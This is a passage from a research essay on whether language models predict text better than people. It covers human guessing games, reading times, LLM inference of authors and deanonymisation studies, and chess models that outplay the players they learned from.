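GPT-2's probabilities now only multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which answer is best. The best answer is p = h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)), the comparison the researchers wanted.

Fifty-four people took part, and the estimate is based on 120 pairs of a context and its real next token. People had a higher perplexity than every model tested, including a toy network with only two layers.

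This result is weaker than the one for accuracy. It assumes that all players have the same probabilities, which the forum post itself calls dubious, and that they answer to maximise their expected score, although some found the scoring hard to understand. People also do worse on this measure if they are bad at stating probabilities. The website offered 11 answers between 1% and 99%, so a player who found one word ten thousand times less likely than the other could record it as at most 99 times less likely. The researchers rounded the models' answers to the same 11 options to keep the comparison fair. When they rounded everyone's answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose significantly but people's hardly changed, which suggests that people had not been making such fine distinctions.

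With so few draws, the method also tends to miss the rare decoys that would raise the estimate, which makes people look better at prediction than they are. The true human perplexity on this task may be even higher than the estimate.

### Whether the contest was fair

Many readers of the forum post thought the comparison was unfair. A person who plays Go against a computer may have trained for years, whereas these players had a few hours at most. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, over roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. That rules out quick improvement, but not improvement after a year of practice.

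The models are also trained on far more words than people encounter. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate that a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the training data of Meta's model Llama 3 contains up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. One commenter replied that the extra reading doesn't matter if the question is which predicts better. A calculator is better than people at arithmetic even though it gets its numbers through a keyboard.

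Language models predict the next word better than people do, but people still learn far more efficiently. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how much data models need, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language. It adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer and are just as intelligent.

Another objection was that the game doesn't measure people's real predictions. The brain constantly anticipates what it will see and hear, and it may predict words very well even if the player can't turn those predictions into typed guesses. The commenter who raised this argued that people must be good at predicting text, since they were better than GPT-3 at mathematics and writing. Others replied that people may do mathematics without relying on text prediction, and pointed out that much of the loss depends on small choices of wording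 that a brain has little reason to learn.

### Evidence from reading speed

People read predictable words faster, so reading times give some indication of what they expected without anyone having to state a guess. For years, the better a language model predicted text, the better its probabilities explained how long readers spent on each word. Studies from around 2022 onwards have found the opposite. Oh and Linzen argue that the newer models predict better than readers do, and so give high probabilities to many words that slow people down.

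Part of their explanation is that models have stored facts that some readers never knew or have forgotten. For example, the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" is hard to predict without knowing where he was born. Models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and the mismatch grew with model size. Models trained on less text matched readers better.

The other part is short-term memory. A language model has access to every earlier word in its context, without fading. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, while people predict them less accurately. Readers also stumble over sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Models have only mild difficulty with these sentences, possibly because they can keep several readings open at once. In several studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words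 made its predictions fit human reading times better.

This supports the result of the guessing game and partly answers the objection about hidden predictions, since no one in these studies had to click on a probability. But the evidence is indirect, because reading times depend on more than prediction, and Oh and Linzen call the evidence about long-term memory preliminary and correlational.

Researchers still ask people for guesses, but mostly to find out whether models guess *like* people. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares human answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. It uses 3,085 sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 human answers. One was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people most often completed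 with "hive". Larger models ranked the answers more as people did, the opposite of the trend for reading times. But when three-quarters of people gave the same word, the model that matched people best gave that word a probability of only about 25%.

Jacobs and Grobol treat this as a flaw in the model's calibration, but it may also reflect how people answer. Someone who thinks "hive" slightly more likely than "swarm" will probably write "hive" every time, much as a model does at a low temperature, so the answers of 100 people can be more concentrated than the beliefs of any of them. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) points out that such guesses also can't reliably measure low probabilities. If no one in a hundred writes a word, its probability could be one in a thousand or one in a million, a difference of about ten bits of loss.

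### Why a better predictor can write worse

GPT-2 beat people at predicting the next word, but it couldn't write a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give a suitable probability to every reasonable one. A network trained to predict therefore uses part of its limited capacity to learn details such as whether a particular writer prefers "earned" or "deserved", which lowers the loss but doesn't make a story any better.

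The loss also barely penalizes occasional nonsense. Suppose a model predicts perfectly, except that at every position it gives 1% of its probability to tokens that make no sense. Real text doesn't contain those tokens, so the only effect on the loss is that every real token gets 99% of the probability it should have. This increases the loss by about 0.015 bits per token and the perplexity by 1%. But when the model writes 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, about ten of them will be nonsense. Its mistakes can also accumulate, as LeCun argues, whereas in the guessing game the website replaces every wrong guess with the real token before the next turn.

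One commenter concluded that whole texts would be a fairer test of language modelling than single tokens, because an article by a person is bound to resemble the articles that people write, whereas one by GPT-3 soon stopped making sense. Another replied that the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a model that is better than people at predicting tokens also gives whole articles higher probability than people do. The second commenter added that if the goal is to produce what people produce, people are perfect at it by definition and no model could be superhuman. Their underlying disagreement was about whether "language modelling" should mean giving accurate probabilities to text or writing it well.

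### What the models are better at

A model can predict the next word better than people do by knowing that Elvis was born in Tupelo, by remembering a name from forty pages earlier, by picking up clues about who is writing, or by knowing how often journalists write "earned". Only the first is knowledge of the world outside the text, and even that may be only a memory of what people wrote about Elvis. Accuracy and perplexity combine these gains, so neither shows how much each contributed.

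Language models predict their dataset better than the people who have tried. The diary model might too, even though it is wrong about the weather. Finding out whether they have learned anything about the world requires a test that checks their answers against something other than the next token.

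## Working out who wrote a text

A text rarely states who wrote it, but readers can sometimes tell anyway. Researchers can check the answer against the real writer, so authorship is a good test of whether a model has learned anything beyond the words. Some language models can infer things about the author of an anonymous paragraph that the paragraph doesn't mention, an ability nicknamed "truesight". *Truesight*, an essay that proposes a test of this ability, calls the writer the strongest predictor of the next token, since an economist and a schoolchild would continue the same sentence differently.

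### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

Suppose two people, Nora and Paul, write equal numbers of unsigned reviews for a website. Where either word would fit, Nora writes "whilst" 80% of the time and "while" 20%. Paul writes "whilst" only 10% of the time. At the first such choice in a new review, a model that can't yet tell them apart should give "whilst" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. If the word turns out to be "whilst", Bayes' rule gives

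P(Nora | "whilst") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

At the next choice, the model should therefore give "whilst" a probability of 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 72%. If Nora uses the word again, its loss is 0.47 bits, compared with 1.15 bits for a model that stayed at 45%.

A model could get this far just by learning that one "whilst" tends to follow another. But suppose Nora also ends her reviews with the price and Paul ends his with a joke. Then a "whilst" in the first line helps to predict the last line. A network could store a separate rule for every pair of habits, but a hundred habits make 4,950 pairs. Keeping a running estimate of who is writing and predicting everything else from that takes much less space. The network can do this without Nora's name. To name her, it would also need something like a signed article elsewhere in its dataset that shows the same habits.

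Weak clues add up quickly. If each clue is twice as likely to come from Nora as from anyone else, and the clues are independent, 17 of them are enough to make her the probable author among 89,000 candidates. It takes more with real clues because they overlap. For example, "whilst" and "towards" both suggest a British writer.

Discussions of truesight often treat three abilities as one: profiling a stranger, naming a known author, and matching two texts by the same unknown person. A model could be good at one and poor at another, and the evidence for each is different.

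### Profiling a stranger

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could see which forum each comment came from and, for the hardest cases, use a search engine, while the language models got only the comments. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

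GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels the researchers were fairly sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), and scored 86% on location. Larger models did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

These scores can't show that GPT-4 is better than people, because the correct answers were the researchers' own readings. Wherever GPT-4 disagreed with them, it lost a point, even if it was right about the Reddit user. A second researcher relabelled about a quarter of the profiles. Where both labellers were fairly sure, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%. So GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader almost as often as another careful reader did, and with less information. Its clear advantage was in speed and cost, as Staab and colleagues estimate that it worked 240 times faster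 than a person at a hundredth of the cost.

An experiment in 2024 avoided the problem with the labels by using essays from a dating site, whose users had stated their own traits. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words by each person. It identified gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. For education the figures were 79% and 56%, and for ethnicity 82% and 60%. It did badly on sexual orientation, scoring 67% when always answering "straight" would have scored 93%. The experiment didn't test human readers. Dating profiles are also easy material, because people write them to describe themselves. Accuracy on gender fell from 90% in one version of the test to 80% on students' essays about set topics, written too recently to be in the model's training data. The model may have memorised some of the dating profiles, or the students' essays may have contained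 fewer clues.

Language models beat specialised software in some comparisons and lose in others. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the gender of 1,900 Twitter users from 100 tweets each. It got 90.2% right without any training for the task, while the best entry in a 2018 competition scored 82.2% after training on 3,000 labelled users. The two percentages come from different samples of users, because the competition's test set wasn't available. In another test, on Reddit posts, GPT-4o narrowly beat a much smaller network trained for the task at guessing gender (76% to 72%), but lost at guessing age (41% to 66%).

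A model might also succeed because it had memorised the comments or because the writers stated the facts openly. To test for memorisation, Staab and colleagues gave several models the beginnings of 720 comments and compared their continuations with the real ones. The close matches were web addresses, well-known jokes and other things that people copy widely online. To test for stated facts, they ran the comments through commercial software that deletes details such as places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, so stated facts had helped a good deal, but it could still often work out where the writer lived from what was left, such as local slang.

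### Naming a known author

According to one early report, the base model of GPT-4 identified Gwern, an essayist who writes under a pseudonym, as the author of a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. This is only one case, but it's useful because nobody had rewarded the base model for identifying people.

Most of the recent demonstrations involve chatbots. The journalist Kelsey Piper regularly gives new models a passage she has never published and asks who wrote it. They usually give "flattering wrong answers", she wrote in an April 2026 post quoted in SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 correctly named her that month from 125 words of a draft about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the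 blogger Scott Alexander. Claude also recognised her writing in a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. To rule out a leak from her account, Piper repeated the test through Anthropic's programming interface and had a friend run it on his own computer.

Other writers soon tried it. Stevens, who describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities, says in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that Claude reliably identified him too. Claude needed 1,132 words from the opening of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify the columnist Megan McArdle, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). Another blogger found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all named him from three unpublished passages, but none of them identified him from the college application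 drafts he had written in 2003.

Since the passages were unpublished, the models can't have memorised them. The models must have compared the passages with what they had learned from the writers' published work, so these cases combine memory with inference. It's less clear that the models recognised the writers' style. Piper concedes that the subject of her application essay, competitive debating, may have identified her, and one of the blogger's passages was an email to the board of a particular organisation. Piper's novel is better evidence for style because she has never published fiction, though her choice of themes might still have helped.

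A more serious doubt is that chatbots may tend to give certain names regardless of the text. When Piper tested Claude on passages by friends who publish little under their own names, it never named the right person, but it did name Piper and others in the same circle. She thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits. One of her readers suggested that Claude's training data included earlier rounds of her guessing game, which would make "Kelsey Piper" a good answer whenever someone asks a chatbot to identify an author. Another reader kept getting Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that his account settings contained a list of writers he liked. After he deleted the list, Claude answered "Kelsey Piper" every time.

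A model that favours certain names can seem better at identifying authors than it is. Suppose a model names Piper for 90% of her own passages and for 2% of passages by other people who write about similar things. If 100 of 10,000 anonymous passages are hers, the model names her correctly 90 times and wrongly 198 times, so its answer "Piper" is right only 31% of the time. A writer who tests only her own work can't detect those wrong answers. Piper's test on her friends, although small, is therefore one of the more informative things she did.

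The published cases are also a biased sample. Piper said that she reveals her private tests only once a model passes them. Gwern, in *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, lists several more demonstrations from 2026, each concerning a single writer. People whom a model fails to recognise have less reason to write about it, though one reported that Claude couldn't identify him from a full draft, even with internet access and a hint about which forum he wrote for. Nobody can work out a success rate from these cases. *Truesight* says that most of the evidence is anecdotal and proposes recruiting writers whose work has never been online, masking the names in their texts, and paraphrasing the sentences to see whether models remain accurate. It also proposes comparing models with human readers and with stylometry software, which identifies authors by measurable habits such as how often they use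 "of" or a semicolon.

Piper compared Claude only with other chatbots, so her results don't show that it is superhuman. A stranger would do worse than Claude on her drafts, but an editor who had worked with her for years might do just as well. That editor probably couldn't also recognise McArdle and a minor blogger from another country, though. If models are superhuman at naming authors, it is most likely because they can recognise so many.

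### Matching two texts by an unknown person

A language model can help link an anonymous account to another account even if it doesn't already know the writer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on a much larger scale than the demonstrations with single writers. For ethical reasons, they mostly used people who weren't really anonymous. One experiment used 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had a system of language models use each LinkedIn profile to find that person among about 89,000 active forum users.

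The system could decline to answer when it was unsure. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it identified 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from one that researchers had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews, identified 0.1%. The older method needs data in a table, such as a list of employers and programming languages, so it was a weak baseline for free text. Lermen and colleagues didn't compare their system with stylometry software.

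Their system also relied mainly on what people wrote about and very little on how they wrote. Stylometry researchers usually try to remove the effect of topic, because two people can write about the same thing. In another experiment, the system had to match 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a general film forum to their activity in several specialist ones, using only the films each person had discussed. Each film is a weak clue, like Nora's "whilst", but several can add up to a match. At a threshold where 90% of answers were right, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

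Lermen and colleagues also tested for false matches, which the demonstrations with single writers do not address. They added people who had no second account to find. They calculated that if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer, a simpler version of their system could still find about 9% of the people who did have a match, with 90% of its answers correct.

The models may have memorised parts of Hacker News and Reddit, which are probably in their training data. But letting the final model reason for longer raised the share of people found in the LinkedIn experiment from 36.0% to 45.1%, and Lermen and colleagues think memory alone can't explain this increase. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since longer reasoning might also help a model recall what it has memorised. The researchers also acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly may be easier to find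 than people who are trying to hide.

In another test, a model with web access tried to name 338 Hacker News users from descriptions without direct identifiers. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, and gave no answer for the rest. Lermen and colleagues say that it did in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they didn't test investigators on the same cases. They think the models use the same clues that a skilled person would, and that the main change is the cost, which was $1 to $4 per profile. The models have beaten one kind of matching software by a wide margin and are far cheaper than investigators, but no result shows that they are more accurate than an investigator with enough time.

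### How much does knowing the author help?

Asking a chatbot who wrote something is a poor way to find out what the network has inferred. Post-training can make the chatbot refuse to answer. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to identify authors much more often than Opus 4.7 did, but this doesn't mean it was worse at recognising them. Chatbots' explanations are also unreliable. Claude justified one correct answer to Piper by claiming that effective altruists famously love the 1942 comedy *To Be or Not to Be*. Piper, who has links with effective altruism, thinks Claude made up the explanation afterwards.

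In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern proposes a measurement that doesn't depend on the model's answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that converts a model's internal activations into a long list of simpler features, most of them zero for any given text. The features that stay active across one author's writing on many different topics make up a "persona". A researcher would run the model on one author's text with another author's persona switched on, and measure how much worse its predictions became.

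The result would be in bits, which Nora's and Paul's reviews can illustrate. A model forced to treat Nora's review as Paul's gives each of her "whilsts" a probability of 10% instead of 80%, which adds 3 bits to the loss. Each "whilst" also multiplies the odds in favour of Nora by 8, or 2³, so it provides 3 bits of evidence that she wrote the review. The extra loss from assuming the wrong author equals the evidence in the text for the right one. When Nora writes "while", the wrong assumption reduces the loss, but averaged over all her choices between the two words, it adds about 2 bits per choice.

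Gwern suggests, as a hypothetical result, that inferring the author of social media text might reduce a model's loss by 0.01 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, this would be under 2% of the total loss of a model like Chinchilla. But over 3,300 characters, or about 600 words, it adds up to 33 bits, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. So if the figure is roughly right, an ability that barely changes the average loss could still identify someone, provided the model knew every candidate's habits. Two writers with similar habits would be harder to tell apart.

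Gwern would also give the model facts about the real author and measure how much of the damage this repaired. He expects age, sex, location and name to account for most of it, and tens of thousands of subtler traits to account for the rest. However, forcing features on might disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the author, which would make inferring the author seem more valuable than it is. Researchers could check this by also forcing on the correct author's persona, taken from other texts, which should do little harm.

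Even without that measurement, the evidence supports a limited version of Sutskever's claim that models learn about the process behind a text. Models often recover facts about a writer that aren't stated in the text, even when they can't have memorised it. Training on prediction encourages this, since those facts help to predict the words. But the writer is the easiest part of the world to learn about in this way, so a model that can identify writers could still be wrong about other things, such as how often it rains. In the diary example from the beginning, the diarist chose every word and decided which days to leave out, whereas the weather affected the text only when the diarist mentioned it.

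## Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

Patel suggested that a model trained to predict people might match them but never surpass them. This is easier to test in chess than in ordinary text, because the rules determine who wins, so researchers don't have to use human opinions as the correct answers. They can also choose whose games go into the dataset. If a model learns only from weak players and then plays better than all of them, learning to predict players doesn't limit it to their level.

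An early hint came from Maia, a family of nine programs that predict human moves, each trained on players of similar skill. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that every version plays above the level it learned from. The weakest version learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently plays at about 1500. Anderson and colleagues compare playing against it to playing against a committee of weak players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. In their blog post *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) cite this result as the main inspiration for a more systematic experiment.

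### Learning from players rated below 1000

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to describe a model that scores higher than every source of its training data. The researchers looked for this effect using about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. The average Lichess player is rated around 1500 and should score about 95% against a player rated 1000. The researchers trained three networks with 50 million parameters each, using only players rated below 1000 for the first, below 1300 for the second and below 1500 for the third.

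Each network is a small language model whose tokens are single characters. A game appears as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network predicts the next character. It never receives the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

To rate the networks, Zhang and colleagues had them play against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. They first rated levels 1, 3 and 5 at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play several hundred games on Lichess against versions of Maia. Each network then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

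At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most likely continuation, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 also played at around 1500, so it only matched the best players in its data. At a temperature of 1, neither of the first two networks outplayed the people it learned from.

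These ratings are somewhat uncertain because they come from games against Stockfish, a program, and a weakened program may make different mistakes than a person would. The ratings of the Stockfish levels also have margins of error of about 45 to 60 points. But neither problem is likely to explain a 500-point gap.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the network capped at 1000 had played at the low temperature. For every position, they compared the move it made with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the network found the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, but in a few it raised the chance of winning by more than five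 percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and a low temperature helps most when a blunder is likely.

### Why copying the average isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved when this kind of improvement is possible. Suppose k players contribute equally to the dataset in every position. Write R₁ for the first player's average score on some measure of good play, R₂ for the next player's, and so on. A network that learns the dataset perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, chooses each move as often as the players do on average. Its score is therefore the average of their scores:

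R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ max(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the model can't beat the best player. More training doesn't help, because the model in this proof already has the lowest loss possible.

Lowering the temperature changes the result. As it approaches 0, the model's score approaches R(likeliest), the score from always playing the most common move. The other main result is that the model beats every player at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if,

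R(likeliest) > max(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)

The model then plays as if the players had voted on each move. (The proofs use a slightly different formula for temperature from the usual one, but both lead to the likeliest move as the temperature approaches 0.)

For example, suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six errors 10% of the time. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it finds the best move with probability 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), or about 73%. Near 0, it plays the best move almost every time, even though no player does so more than 40% of the time. This works whenever the best move is more common than any single error, even if players choose it less than half the time.

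Suppose the players still find the best move 40% of the time, but make the same tempting error the other 60%. At temperature 1, the model is right 40% of the time. At 0.5 it is right only 31% of the time, and near 0 it is always wrong. Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors but makes common ones more frequent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote works in two simple cases. In one, a single player usually makes the best move and otherwise picks at random. In the other, each player knows a different kind of position and guesses everywhere else. Suppose there are ten such specialists and a position has 20 legal moves. The one who knows the position plays the best move, and the other nine guess. The best move gets 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/20) = 14.5% of the choices and every other move gets 4.5%, so the vote picks the best move.

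Real errors are less random. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues also show a position where Maia predicts that players will choose a tempting wrong move until they reach a rating of around 1500, so weaker players would probably choose it even if they voted.

The proofs also assume that every player has views on every position. But most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the dataset, so there are no votes to count. The network has to estimate which move players would choose in a position that none of them faced, by relating it to positions they did face. The vote explains why a low temperature removes mistakes, but not how the network can make this estimate.

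### Why the network capped at 1500 didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues think the network capped at 1500 failed to surpass its players because their games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, so removing the mistakes recovers the better player. A player rated 1500 may not resemble a mistake-prone player rated 2000, because the stronger player may know things the weaker one doesn't, and a vote among players who lack that knowledge won't supply it.

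They measured variety by dividing the entropy of the players' moves in each position by its maximum, the base-2 logarithm of the number of legal moves. With 32 legal moves, the maximum is 5 bits. If players choose evenly among four of those moves, the entropy is 2 bits and the score is 0.4. If they all make the same move, the score is 0. The average score was highest for the dataset capped at 1000 and lowest for the one capped at 1500, as the explanation predicts. But the measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game. Variety also isn't enough, since players can disagree widely and still make one error more often than the best move.

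An artificial task allowed better control over how much the experts differed. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten categories, each using an inaccurate copy of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best expert when the experts' rules differed enough and the model's temperature was low.

The network's size might also explain the chess result. All three networks reached about the same level, whatever the rating limit on the players they learned from. A network of the same size that Adam Karvonen trained on stronger games also played at about 1500, below the average rating in its dataset. Perhaps 50 million parameters and this amount of training aren't enough to play much better. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

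Zhang and colleagues also gave several language models questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved their answers. This suggests that the same mechanism works in text, but the experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. The researchers also caution that removing errors, as in the chess result, offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

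### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates. In denoising, the model removes their scattered errors, as a vote does. In selection, it answers each question as the relevant specialist would. In generalisation, it combines facts from different people into an answer that none of them had.

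To test these, the researchers generated an imaginary world of about 25,000 people, places and other things connected by 54,500 facts. They invented the names, so no model could already know the answers. They simulated writers who each knew part of this world and described it in simple sentences, then trained language models on that text.

In the denoising test, each writer knew only a fraction of the facts and replaced the rest with random errors of the same type, such as the wrong country for a birthplace. With 100 writers who each got 20% of the facts right, a small model reached more than 80% accuracy at temperature 0, because about 20 writers agreed on the correct country while the other 80 named many different ones. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the proof about averages predicts.

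Selection can work even at temperature 1 when people don't contribute equally to every question. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of their text in their own field, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, which beats both. The imitator scores only 70% if they write equally about both fields, and 58% if each writes 80% of their text in the other's field.

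For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampled in this way can beat both only if the average over all questions of

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

is greater than zero. Here rₐ is how well a answers a question, and gₐ is the share of the text about it that comes from a. In other words, whoever knows more about a question must tend to write more about it.

Their experiment divided the imaginary world into 5,000 subject areas. A setting, α, controlled how closely writers kept to what they knew. A writer who knew a share s of an area's facts included each fact from that area with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, someone who knew half of an area's facts included half of them on average, and at α = 0 they included all of them. With enough writers and a high α, the model became almost perfectly accurate, although each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. Accuracy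 rose as writers kept more closely to their own areas. Part of the gain may still have come from voting, since the wrong answers were again random substitutes.

Cunningham reached the same conclusion about specialists two years earlier. A model answers questions about fish like an ichthyologist because ichthyologists write so much of the text about fish. For the same reason, it may answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. He expects imitation to produce poor answers on conspiracy theories and other subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate.

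Generalisation was much harder. To answer "What award did the film's screenwriter receive?", a model might have to combine one writer's knowledge of who wrote the screenplay with another's knowledge of which award that person received. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on six million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 combined facts where the same writer knew both parts. It learned the single facts almost perfectly. On questions that combined facts from different writers, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised its score to 37%.

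They argue that a network might learn to combine facts because memorising 80,000 combined answers requires 80,000 entries, whereas looking up one fact and then another requires only the 54,500 single facts and a small procedure for chaining them. Chaining was the simpler solution by that count, yet the model in their experiment still failed on about two-thirds of the new combinations. This resembles the earlier argument that modelling the world is an efficient way to predict text, and the result shows that training may only partly find the efficient solution.

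When the model wrote down the screenwriter's name before giving the award, its accuracy rose to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection. The model no longer has to combine the facts internally, because each step requires only one fact that some writer knew.

### What imitation could add to human knowledge

Cunningham lists five mechanisms: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. The first three closely match the 2025 taxonomy, and the other two go beyond it.

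| Cunningham | Abreu and colleagues | Source of the advantage | Relation to what people already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Denoising | Scattered errors cancel out | Usually within it |
| Specialisation | Selection | The people who know most about a question write most about it | Within it, since a specialist knew the answer |
| Interpolation | Generalisation | Facts from different people combine | Can go beyond any one person |
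| Priors | No direct match | The model looks for different patterns in the same observations | Can go beyond everyone |
| Tacit knowledge | No match | The model uses judgments that people can make but can't explain | Can go beyond what people can state or produce |

Denoising is more limited for chess moves than for numbers. An average can be a number that nobody guessed, but a vote can only choose a move that some of the voters would have made. Voting can produce a better game than any of the voters could play, but in each position it can't choose a better move than the best voter there. This is why Cunningham thinks his super-strong grade, which compares the model with the best person on each question, requires one of the last three mechanisms.

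His model of interpolation can be illustrated with a balance that shows the difference in weight between its two pans. One worker puts three boxes in the left pan and reads 8 kilograms, then moves the second box to the right pan and reads 4, so the second box weighs 2 kilograms. Another worker also starts with all three boxes on the left and reads 8, then moves only the third box and reads 6, so the third box weighs 1 kilogram. Neither worker can be sure what the balance would show with both the second and third boxes on the right. A model trained on both workers' readings could infer that it would show 2 kilograms. A person who read both sets of readings could do the same, so the model's advantage comes from having all the readings.

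The evidence from real language models was thin when Cunningham wrote in 2023. He mentions that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up about 0.02% of its training words, and infers that it could answer some that no Catalan speaker could. This is plausible, but nobody had tested Catalan speakers on such questions. He also had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could.

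Priors are the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its data. Generalisation already depends on one, the preference for simple solutions, but Cunningham is thinking of patterns that people have missed. He imagines a model trained on old astronomical observations that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. The model might predict new observations correctly if given the prompt "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", which calls for the observation itself. The question "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" calls for what an astronomer would say. The sailors' logbooks and letters differed in the same way. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which seems closest to this case.

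Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't describe. Many people can tell that a summary is good but couldn't write one as good themselves. A model that learns to predict their judgments can search for a summary they would rate highly. Cunningham cites a model trained on such ratings whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may not have been trying to please the same raters. The search contributes as much as the imitation here, since a model that only copied human summaries wouldn't be expected to write better ones.

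### Estimating how well the players play

Selection requires a model to recognise what kind of person it is imitating. In chess, the player's strength is an important part of this, since a master and a beginner make different moves in the same position. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a network estimates strength when the text doesn't mention it. He trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the characters of 16 million Lichess games.

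Karvonen then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations, to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random parameters, so some signs of strength are easy to find even without training. When predicting the exact rating instead, the average error was 150 points for the trained network and 215 for the untrained one. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess would be fairly close.

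A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Karvonen also changed the network's activations. He first averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a list of 512 numbers called a skill vector. Adding this vector to the activations should make the network predict stronger play, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

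Adding the vector helped most in games that began with 20 random moves. In ordinary games, the larger network scored 69.6% against Stockfish's lowest level, which is rated about 1300, with a draw counting as half a win. After a random opening, its score fell to 16.7%. The network may have been predicting weak play, rather than failing because it had memorised typical games and couldn't handle unfamiliar positions. When Karvonen applied his probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players. People who open with random-looking moves are usually bad at chess, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to bad moves later in the game.

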